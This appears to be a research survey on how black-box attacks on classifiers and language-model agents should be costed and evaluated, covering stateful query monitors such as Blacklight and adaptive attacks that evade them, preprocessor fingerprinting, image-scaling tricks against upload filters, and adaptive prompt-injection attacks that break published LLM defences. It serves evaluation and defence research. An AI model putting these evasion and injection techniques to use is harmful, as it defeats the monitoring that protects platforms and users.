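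Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that attacks designed only to avoid flags give no weight to unflagged queries. They point out that the modified HopSkipJump can send around a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, 100 flags use up ten accounts. A million posts at 2,400 a day would take about 400 accounts if the attacker opened a new one whenever one reached its daily limit. But a single account could send them all in about 14 months, so the number of accounts needed for unflagged queries depends on how quickly the attacker wants to finish.

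Salmani and colleagues propose a search that adapts to the cost of flagged queries. If a flagged query costs $r$ times as much as an unflagged one, the attacker tests a point $1/(r+1)$ of the way from the passing end of the interval. With 1,000 steps and $r=100$, the first test is at step 10. If the site posts that blend, 990 steps remain, and if it blocks the blend, 10 remain. The method is ordinary bisection when $r=1$ and approaches a line search as $r$ grows. At $r=1{,}000$, bisection cost about 2.5 times as much as this method. The researchers also moved HopSkipJump's random tests slightly into the passing region, so that the target flags fewer of them, and gave the flagged results more weight to compensate. Together the two changes reduced the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

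*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critical review of research on such attacks, argues that neither approach is good enough, because even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. If a moderator sees 79 blocked versions of one picture in an afternoon, spreading them across 12 accounts does little to hide the attack. The cost formula doesn't account for this because it adds the same amount for each flag, regardless of earlier flags.

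### Defences that watch the sequence of queries

Unflagged queries can also reveal an attacker. In a line search, each picture is almost identical to the one before, which is unusual for an ordinary user. A stateful defence records past queries and checks them for such patterns, whereas a stateless one checks each query separately.

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that keeps a history of the pictures each account submits. A neural network turns every picture into a list of 256 numbers, with similar-looking pictures getting similar lists. The defence measures the average distance from each new picture's list to the 50 nearest lists in the account's history, and cancels the account if that distance is too small. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of the ordinary pictures in their training set, a rate that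 would mean 1,000 false alarms a day on a site with a million daily uploads.

In tests of targeted attacks that saw only labels, on the small CIFAR-10 images, the Boundary Attack always succeeded eventually, but it took an average of 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections. An attack that estimates gradients from random directions triggered 6,377 detections. Both attacks triggered one detection for every 51 queries, which is close to the maximum rate for a defence that needs 50 earlier images to raise an alarm.

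Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with "query blinding", which disguises each query so that it looks unlike the others but should still get the same label. Changing the brightness or rotating the picture helped little. The best version used a neural network trained to produce the disguises. It succeeded on 76% of attempts but triggered 97 detections on average, so each success would have used up about 97 accounts.

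That defence fails if an attacker can afford enough accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) therefore proposes a defence that compares each query with earlier ones from all users and rejects it if it is too similar to any of them. To do this quickly, the defence rounds the pixel values, converts short runs of them into hashes (compact codes), and looks for overlaps with the stored codes. It often detected attacks after a handful of queries. In simulations where attackers knew the exact gradient at every step, it caught 100% of one kind of attack and 81% of another.

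Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that a stateful defense's rejections help an attacker. From each rejection, the attacker learns that two queries were too similar, and can so find out how different queries have to be and make them just different enough. If the defense still rejects a query, the attacker replaces it with another. Feng and colleagues adapted six attacks this way and tried each on 100 images per dataset, with up to 100,000 queries per image.

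None of the six unmodified attacks succeeded against Blacklight. In each of three datasets, the best adapted attack succeeded on 99% to 100% of images. On ImageNet photographs, the adapted gradient-estimation attack always succeeded, using 10,551 queries on average, but the adapted versions of HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack succeeded on only 50% and 38% of images. At the prices of commercial services, the defence added between less than $1 and about $18 to the cost of a successful attack.

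Feng and colleagues didn't need their new method against the 2019 defence, because ordinary attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of images with between 2 and 21 accounts. The difference from the hundreds of accounts in the original paper is partly due to easier conditions, since some of these attacks used the model's scores or counted any wrong label as a success. But faster attacks also explain some of it, since HopSkipJump needed only 21 accounts to produce a chosen class using labels alone.

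A defender can also flag queries that are less similar to each other, but this flags more innocent users. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, its false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every attack they tried still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such defences can detect at a given false-positive rate.

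*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) proposes a second check to ease this trade-off. Innocent queries, such as frames from a security camera, can look alike, but the model's scores for them shouldn't follow a trend. In an attack, each query depends on earlier results, so the scores drift. The defence collects similar pictures and tests their scores for this drift. It measures similarity using secret random settings, which make the measure harder for an attacker to learn. On ImageNet it detected nearly all attack queries with an average false-positive rate of 6%, compared with 42% for Blacklight at its default settings. More than a quarter of the innocent pictures were camera stills, which put Blacklight at a disadvantage.

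Lee and colleagues also tried two attacks adapted by Feng's method, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. This is weak evidence that the defence is secure, because they used only 20 images per dataset and their versions of the attacks also had a 0% success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98%.

Attackers have also adapted to defences for language models. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that groups similar queries from all users. The tests used 35 harmful requests, with a budget of 9,600 or 250,000 queries per request, depending on the attack. The defence reduced the success rate of one unmodified attack from 77% to 0% and of another from 80% to 9%, but attacks adapted to it succeeded up to 100% of the time. The defence also blocked 3.5%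 of ordinary queries, ten times as many as a stateless filter. The researchers built their own implementation from general-purpose models, so a company's purpose-built system might do better.

As of late 2026, stateful defences reliably stop attackers who don't account for them, and they make other attackers do more work. No published stateful defence has withstood a strong adaptive attack.

### Patient attackers and shared costs

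Debenedetti and colleagues stopped every attack at 1,000 flagged queries per picture because they doubted that anyone could send more to a system with any monitoring. That limit is sensible for one person with a few accounts but may understate what a patient or well-organised attacker can do.

Chen and colleagues estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to get past their defence, assuming the attacker uses a single account and knows when the next query would trigger a detection. If the defence remembers queries for 100 hours, the attacker has to wait that long 97 times to attack one picture, which takes more than a year. If it remembers the last 10,000 queries instead, the attacker can clear the history by submitting random pictures. The attack then costs about $1,500 at Google Cloud Vision's prices, compared with $20 without the defence.

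An attacker with many accounts avoids most of this burden. The defence can't act until an account has sent more than 50 pictures, so someone with about 300 accounts could run the whole Boundary Attack undetected. After 100 hours the accounts' histories would be empty, and the attacker could use the same accounts on the next picture. A store shared by all users, like Blacklight's, prevents this, but it also has to be cleared periodically. The Blacklight paper assumes a daily reset and estimates that an attacker who waited for each one would need about three years for the fastest successful attack. Feng and colleagues succeeded without waiting for resets, using a few thousand queries.

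Attackers can also reuse their work across targets. Suppose that an attacker uses up 137 accounts finding a single change that works on many images, like those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and then applies it to 100 forbidden pictures. That is 1.37 accounts per picture, which a gang might accept even if no individual uploader would. An attacker can likewise train a substitute model once and use it for many pictures.

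Debenedetti and colleagues recommend reporting both total and flagged queries, so that readers can estimate the cost of an attack using their own prices for each. Because costs can be shared, an evaluation should also separate one-off costs from the cost of each further target. It should state how many accounts the attack used, how long it took and what monitoring was active. Computing time on the attacker's own machine adds to the cost. Success rates at several budgets are more useful than a rate at one budget, because they show what an attacker would gain by continuing.

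Queries used in failed attempts should be counted too. The adapted gradient-estimation attack on ImageNet never failed, so its average of 10,551 queries covers every attempt. For HopSkipJump, Feng and colleagues report an average of 27,620 queries, but this covers only the half of the attempts that succeeded. If each failed attempt used its full budget of 100,000 queries, the attack needed nearly 128,000 queries per success.

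## The model and the system around it

Most of the query counts so far come from attacks on a bare classifier, which receives exactly the numbers the attacker chose. An upload filter has more parts. The site reads the picture from a file that stores each colour value as a whole number, shrinks it to the size the classifier accepts, and perhaps crops or compresses it. Each of these steps is a preprocessor. The classifier then returns a score, which the site compares with a threshold to decide whether to block the picture. With the same model, a picture that scores 0.45 for "inappropriate" passes if the threshold is 0.5 but is blocked if it is 0.4. The site also logs what each account does, and its engineers can change any of these parts at any time.

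Let $t$ be the preprocessor and $f$ the classifier. An attack on the bare model succeeds if a change $\delta$ makes $f(x+\delta)$ wrong, but an attacker who uploads the changed input to the full system needs $f(t(x+\delta))$ to be wrong.

### What one preprocessor does to an attack

Sitawarin and colleagues measured how much preprocessing affects black-box attacks. They ran four label-only attacks, including the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, on ResNet-18, a small image classifier. Each attack had 5,000 queries per picture, and the researchers averaged the L2 size of the changes over 1,000 pictures. Without preprocessing, a standard attack fooled the classifier with an average change of 3.7. When the system first shrank each picture from 1,024 pixels a side to 224, HopSkipJump at its default settings needed an average change of 28.5, more than seven times as large.

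Tuning the settings closed part of the gap, reducing the 28.5 to 16.5. More queries did not close the rest. The researchers gave another attack, QEBA, between 500 and 50,000 queries per picture, and the changes it made to the pictures stopped shrinking after about 10,000. At every query limit, they were at least 4.5 times as large as those made by a version adapted to the resizing.

The table gives the average change that HopSkipJump needed with its best settings, when the attacker wanted any wrong label.

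| Preprocessor | Attack unaware of it | Attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping, 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bilinear resizing, 1,024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 8 bits (256 levels) | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Rounding to 4 bits (16 levels) | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

### Changes that never reach the classifier

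Sitawarin and colleagues explain the gap by invariance, meaning that a preprocessor gives the same output for many different inputs, so many of the attacker's changes have no effect. Nearest-neighbour resizing is the simplest case, because it keeps some pixels and discards the others. Shrinking a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 50,176 pixels keeps about 4.8% of them. An attacker who alters one pixel at a time would therefore waste about 95 queries in every 100.

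HopSkipJump spreads noise over the whole picture, so each query changes some pixels that count, but about 95% of the noise is lost. Suppose that fooling the classifier takes a change of L2 size $d$ in the pixels that survive. If the attacker spreads the change evenly, those pixels hold only 4.8% of its squared size, and the size of the whole change has to be

$$\ell = d\,\sqrt{\frac{1024^2}{224^2}} \approx 4.57\,d$$

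With $d=3.6$ this gives 16.5, which is what the tuned attack needed. The same calculation for cropping gives 4.1, close to the measured 4.2.

The result for resizing depends on how the change is measured, because a larger picture has more values over which to spread it. The 3.6 on the small picture and the 16.5 on the large one both average about 2.4 of the 255 steps per colour value, so the larger change may be no easier to see. If the budget applied to each pixel instead of the whole picture, the tuned attack would lose much less from this kind of resizing. JPEG compression and rounding leave the size of the picture unchanged, so this objection does not apply to them.

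Almost every real system rounds its inputs, but earlier black-box attacks ignored this. HopSkipJump estimates which direction to move in by adding very faint noise to a picture. Noise with a total L2 size of 0.1, spread over the 150,528 values of a small colour picture, shifts a typical value by about 0.07 of a rounding step, so saving the picture removes the noise. An attacker who made 100 noisy copies would then upload 100 identical files, get identical answers and learn nothing. In the test with 8-bit rounding, HopSkipJump needed an average change of 29.1 at its default settings and 5.0 after tuning.

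### Identifying the preprocessor

An attacker who knows the preprocessor can avoid most of these wasted queries. If the site shrinks pictures to 224 pixels a side, the attacker can run the whole attack at that size, so the site won't shrink the pictures. The attacker then computes the smallest change to the original large picture that produces the successful small one after resizing. For rounding and JPEG compression, the attacker instead passes the noise through a copy of the preprocessor before sending it, so that the queries test changes that survive.

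The attacker first has to find out which preprocessor the system uses. Sitawarin and colleagues do this by guessing and checking:

1. The attacker finds two pictures that differ by one step in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
2. The attacker guesses a preprocessor and alters both pictures in ways that the guessed preprocessor would erase.
3. If the guess is right, both labels stay the same. If it is wrong, the alterations reach the classifier and will probably change at least one label, because the pictures are so close to the decision boundary.

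Sitawarin and colleagues tried this on models hosted by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, where they could check their answers against published settings. They needed about 52 queries on average to identify a crop, 70 for a JPEG quality setting and 49 for a commonly used resizing method. Identifying the resizing took 632 when they allowed for any size between 200 and 800 pixels. The attacker has to do this only once and can then attack any number of pictures. However, the method works only if the true preprocessor is on the attacker's list of guesses. It would also bring penalties on a site with an upload filter, because the site blocks one of the two pictures every time the attacker sends it. The researchers report only total queries and don't count the blocked ones separately.

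They conclude that accounting correctly for the preprocessor matters more than using a stronger attack, and the table supports this for single preprocessors. The claim that adapted attacks work as well as attacks on the bare model is too broad. Against a compression method based on a neural network, adaptation reduced the average change needed only from 25.1 to 15.8. It also helped less when the system applied several preprocessors in sequence. One targeted attack needed a change of 19.1 on the bare model and 122.4 when the system resized, cropped and rounded each picture. The adapted version still needed 97.9.

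A bare-model test therefore overstates the danger from attackers who know nothing about the preprocessing. But stopping those attackers does not make a system robust, because an attacker may need only about 50 queries to identify the preprocessing. Preprocessing can even help the attacker. With JPEG compression, the adapted attack needed less than half as much change to the image as it did on the bare model. Sitawarin and colleagues also note that published defences based on preprocessing have mostly failed against attackers with white-box access.

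An attacker can also target the preprocessor. In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a large picture that becomes a different one when the system shrinks it. With nearest-neighbour resizing, an uploader could in principle place a picture of a cat in the 4.8% of pixels that the resizing keeps and leave the forbidden picture in the rest. The classifier would correctly label the cat, and the site would post the forbidden picture at full size. Testing the model alone could not reveal this failure, because the model classifies its input correctly.

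### Attacks on a cloud service

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Distributed Black-box Attack*, give the experiments behind *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, the workshop paper on attacks against cloud services. They trace the high success rates in earlier studies to several mistakes:

- **Skipping the encoding.** Researchers added their changes to the raw numbers, although customers usually send compressed files. JPEG compression can remove part of the change.
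- **Sending impossible pictures.** One attack produced pixel values below 0 or above 255 while estimating gradients, which a cloud service would reject.
- **Changing the picture after resizing.** This assumes that the attacker knows the input size of the hidden model, and it leaves far fewer pixels to search.
- **Ignoring time.** A local model can answer more than 100 queries a second, while a cloud service typically takes between half a second and two seconds for one.

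To avoid these mistakes, Wu and colleagues built their own image-classification service on Microsoft's cloud, using three well-known public models. They attacked it with 1,000 photographs, allowing at most 1,000 queries per photograph and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. They then compared the results with the same attacks on local copies. Square Attack succeeded less often against the service and needed more queries. An attack that estimates gradients did much worse, because many of the pixels it tested had no effect on the resized image. The simple random search of Guo and colleagues succeeded on only about 5% of photographs in both settings, so its results are little help in comparing the two.

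The service was not commercial. Wu and colleagues used Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, another image-recognition service, only to measure response times. Their result therefore supports the explanation based on encoding and resizing, but does not provide a success rate for any company's product. Their attackers also did not try to identify the preprocessor, so the lower rates apply to unaware attackers, as in the previous experiment.

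Time was an obstacle. A comparison on 100 photographs took 120 hours, and the researchers estimated that 1,000 could take more than 50 days. But cloud services spread work over many machines, so an attacker can send queries for several pictures at once. Doing so cut the total time by a factor of about five without much effect on success rates. The gain depends on the provider. Google answered 20 simultaneous queries in 1.1 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds for one, while Imagga took 22 seconds for 20.

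Cruder attacks had done well on real services. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (2019) tested detectors of violence, pornography and politicians' faces on the platforms of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. Attacks based on ordinary image processing succeeded nearly 100% of the time, and the platforms acknowledged the weaknesses when the researchers reported them. Large, simple edits probably survive resizing and compression better than finely calculated noise. These 2019 figures don't describe today's detectors, but they are a reason not to take the failure of a delicate attack as a sign that a service is safe.

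### Judging the whole system

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* goes further, arguing that researchers should stop judging the model in isolation. Under the usual threat model, the paper argues, an attacker can ignore any defence outside the model, so a defence counts only if it makes the model nearly perfect. All 31 defences against adversarial examples in a widely used IBM software library either filter the model's inputs or alter the model. Ordinary security practice adds other barriers. A login page, for example, locks an account after a few wrong passwords, so it doesn't have to withstand unlimited guessing.

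The paper tests this idea on a small image classifier. Without monitoring, Square Attack succeeded in all 100 trials. It succeeded in 24 against a version of Blacklight that stored the previous 50 queries, and in 13 when the classifier was also trained on adversarial examples. The attacker needed more queries to fool the more robust model, which gave Blacklight more chances to detect the attack, so robustness and monitoring reinforced each other. However, an attacker who sent enough harmless images between the attack queries could clear Blacklight's memory and succeed almost every time.

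Several real cases in the same paper had causes outside the model. Proofpoint, an email-security company, attached its spam detector's scores to the emails it scanned. Researchers collected the scores, trained a substitute model on them and used it to get past the detector. Removing the scores would have made this harder without changing the model. In China, two fraudsters used a modified phone to bypass its camera and feed faked faces into a facial-recognition system. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* matches similar cases with system design changes that could have reduced the risk, often at lower cost than a more robust model.

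The case for system-level defences is strongest against attackers who have to experiment on the target. Logging suspicious queries does not stop someone who has prepared an adversarial image in advance, perhaps on a substitute model, and the critics concede that only a robust model helps in that case. System-level defences also have weaknesses, as the attacks on stateful detectors show. An evaluation should therefore report both how often the attack fools the model and how often it achieves the attacker's goal with every other part of the system switched on. The first measure helps engineers decide what to repair, and the second is closer to the risk that the site's users face.

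### Testing a service that changes

Only the live service includes every part of the system, but a tester may not know which version is running. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 language-model endpoints, the addresses where customers send queries, for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities for the first word or word fragment of the reply. These vary slightly even when the version stays the same, because a query may run on different hardware or alongside different customers' queries. The researchers therefore looked for large, lasting shifts.

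Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 were to models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. Suspected changes averaged 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random at that rate, a three-month test of one endpoint has about a 19% chance of including one. The researchers could not tell whether a change came from a new model or from new hardware or software. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, and none gave details.

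Their method needs log-probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that needs only the model's text output. It searches for inputs on which a tiny change to the model greatly alters the answers, then regularly checks the model's answers to those inputs.

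A tester can also reach the wrong model. *KBF* (2026) found that seven of 28 endpoints run by resellers did not match the models they claimed to offer. Even with the right model, the surrounding system may differ. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) report in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure by default applies content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine developers in their study gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their queries was the one in its published safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible for at least some services. Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents and keeps old versions available.

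Changes to a deployed system make a failed replication hard to interpret. If an attack worked in March and fails in June, the company may have fixed the weakness, moved a threshold or replaced the model for unrelated reasons. Testers can at least record dates and version names, save every query and answer, and repeat a fixed set of ordinary inputs throughout the test to detect large changes.

Small samples add to the uncertainty. The early commercial tests stopped at three to five images, partly because queries to a live service are slow and cost money. An attack that works only 55% of the time would succeed on all five images in about one of every 20 five-image tests. Such a small test can show that a service is vulnerable, but it gives little indication of how vulnerable the service is.

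### Permission to test

A tester who attacks a live service looks much like a real attacker and may face the same penalties. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reports that AI companies often claim to support independent research without stating which tests their rules allow. Researchers were unsure whether they could run their tests, even where companies rarely enforced the rules. Midjourney, an image-generation company, had threatened to suspend accounts or take legal action over research into copyright.

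Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of the nine developers still limited benchmarking in 2026. Cohere prohibited it explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader rules against using their services to compete with them, which could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access under a rule of this kind, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. That dispute was between competitors, so it does not show that a company would treat academic testers the same way.

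Permission from the company removes the legal risk, and Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they extracted the last layers of its models. But a company that must approve each test can refuse the ones most likely to embarrass it. The 2024 paper therefore called for a safe harbour, a promise that researchers acting in good faith would not face suspension or legal action. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to provide one for benchmarking for auditing, governance or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set time. This was still a proposal in August 2026.

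## Fixed test sets, adaptive attacks and human testers

A tester who has permission and knows which version is running still has to choose the attacks. A static test takes the least work, because the tester sends every system the same list of known attacks. The engineers behind the upload filter might collect 1,000 altered pictures that fooled earlier filters and count how many the new one blocks. In an adaptive attack, the tester keeps changing the attack to suit the filter being tested until it works or the budget runs out.

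Suppose the new filter blocks all 1,000 pictures. This suggests that it can stop attacks made for other filters, but if the engineers trained it on the same pictures, it may only have memorised them. A static test also covers only a short list of attacks written in advance, and the uploader can try others. Static tests are still an easy way to compare models on identical inputs, or to check that an update has not reopened an old weakness.

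### Thirteen defences for image classifiers

Researchers on adversarial examples had largely accepted this argument by 2020. Almost nobody who proposed a defence in 2017 tested it against adaptive attacks, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly everyone did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen of the newer defences, taken from three leading machine-learning conferences, and broke all of them. They used white-box access, the setting in which the designers had claimed robustness. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the thirteen are not a random sample, but they reported every one they chose.

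Almost all of the thirteen teams had tried adaptive attacks on their own defences. Often they had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Others had told the attack to maximise a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the teams' own. Although they had the models' weights, a black-box method sometimes worked better than following gradients. Twelve teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

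No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences. The researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because someone has to work out where each defence is weak.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, including Carlini and Tramèr, reported that work on language models had slipped back to static tests. For *The Attacker Moves Second* they attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which fall into four groups:

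- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the text the model receives, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted material.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that try to detect attacks.
- Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about.

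The study defines three access settings: white-box access, black-box access with scores, and black-box access with only the generated text. It uses four families of attack, based on gradients, reinforcement learning, search and human ingenuity. All four repeat the same loop of proposing candidate attacks, scoring them, keeping the best and updating the method. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

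The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the designers had reported success rates near zero. Reinforcement learning succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The search attack succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign, whose designers had reported 2% on a static test. Against Data Sentinel, the attack diverted the model to a different task, which the model performed with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model with no defence.

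The researchers tested seven of the defences on two commercial models using AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents. Agents are language models that act through tools such as email. The static attack was one fixed template. The search attack could send up to 800 queries per test case.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
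|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack always failed on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A designer who added any of these defences and ran only that test would have recorded a perfect score that was not due to the defence. The search attack succeeded on 47% to 81% of the same cases.

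The table also shows that the headline figure of 90% depends on the model behind the defence. With GPT-5 Mini, no defence let through more than 81% of attacks. The researchers expect that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they did not test this. PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 74% to 39%.

### What the attackers knew

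The 2025 researchers considered gradient methods unreliable on text and recommended the other three families. They based this mostly on experience. They ran a gradient attack only on RPO, where it succeeded in 96% of cases, almost as often as reinforcement learning.

Tests of the defence MELON show how much an attacker gains from knowing a defence's design. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs. With Llama 3.3 70B as the model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases without any knowledge of MELON and in 95% when the attacker knew its full design. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped some attacks, but not most.

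Several of the other attacks used information that a customer would not have. The search attack on the classifiers received the classifier's confidence score and verdict after each attempt. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the model assigned to chosen text, and the attacking model was given an explanation of how the defence worked. These results justify rejecting a claim of robustness, but they do not show how often someone with only a chat window would succeed.

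The researchers set large budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attack would take. Successful searches often took few queries, with a median between 13 and 110 depending on the model and the defence.

The researchers mostly tested defences one at a time, while a company might combine several. They did put MetaSecAlign, a specially trained model, behind each of the other seven defences in the table, and the search still succeeded 64% to 99% of the time. They followed each designer's own test procedure where they could, so the twelve results do not form a ranking. They also left out defences such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. Such a design would automatically defeat most of the chosen attacks, but it suits only a limited range of tasks. The twelve failures are therefore strong evidence against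 prompts, training and filters, but little evidence about defences that restrict what an agent can do.

### People compared with automated search

The same researchers held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks and could watch the agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers compared people with the search attack on 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both had tried. At least one person succeeded on each combination, while the search succeeded on 69% of them.

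This comparison favours the people because it compares everyone who tried a task with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29 tasks. The best succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The result is clearer evidence for using many different testers than for preferring people to machines.

A defence can also make attacks succeed less often without stopping them all. In one task on Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of people's submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, the success rate was 28.8% without Spotlighting and 43.7% with it. Each comparison covers a single task, and the participants varied in skill and effort, so the second result does not prove that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable.

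### Teams of AI attackers

By autumn 2026, AI models could do much of the adapting themselves. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) described a Google DeepMind attack in which 16 copies of a model work in eight pairs. The copies share notes and their best attempts, and can query the target up to 320 times in total. In each of the test's 100 scenarios, they tried to make an agent take one specific action unrelated to its user's request.

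The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded, first with an older attacking model and then with the strongest one.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
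| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon was much harder to divert than the earlier Gemini models. None of the three Flash models broke it within 150 queries, so a tester who used only those attackers would have given it a perfect score. A stronger attacker with more queries would have succeeded in a third of the scenarios. An adaptive test can go out of date much as a static one does, because its result depends on how capable the attacker was at the time.

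Attackers also did better with more information. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking Gemini 3.8 Flash with no prepared strategies, succeeded in 65% of scenarios within 150 queries. It succeeded in 95% when it could add each successful attack to a shared record and use that record in later scenarios. In a separate test, Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked another copy of itself, and its success rate rose from 27% to 39% when it could read the target's reasoning.

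These rates probably overstate the danger to a real user. Kurakin and colleagues chose actions at random, most of them harmless, because they wanted to test whether a model ignores planted instructions, not whether it recognises harm. A model that would refuse to delete someone's files might still agree to these actions. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that Google places around its Gemini models. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, they left those safeguards on and used a weaker attacker with about 25 queries per case. It succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 cases, compared with 2 for an existing public attack.

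The 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong for prompt injection. People still designed the attack and its scoring, but they didn't have to work out a new approach for each target. Other testers may find it hard to reproduce such results, because most researchers who build adaptive attackers keep the code or the attacking model private to prevent misuse. Static lists of attacks are easier to share, which is one reason they remain common.

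### Public competitions

Testing a system by having people attack it is often called red-teaming. Gray Swan, an American AI-security company, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack anonymised models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one held in March and April 2025 and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants broke every model on every type of task. Indirect prompt injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

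The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. A single query made a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the settings, and with 10 to 100 queries most models failed in nearly all settings. These counts show how quickly someone with a good collection of attacks can succeed. A newcomer would need longer because they would first have to find the attacks.

Government institutes paid for the contest, and the UK institute and its American counterpart coordinated the judging. Automatic graders gave a first verdict, and experts from the two institutes settled appeals. Both institutes also received the full data from a follow-up contest, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. In that contest, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

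The follow-up drew 464 people, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants were not running out of ideas when the contest ended.

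Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Participants could read the whole conversation in which their text would appear, and they knew exactly which action to aim for. Someone who plants text in a public web page usually knows neither the conversation nor the action. But participants could not adapt to the agent over several turns, whereas some real attackers could.

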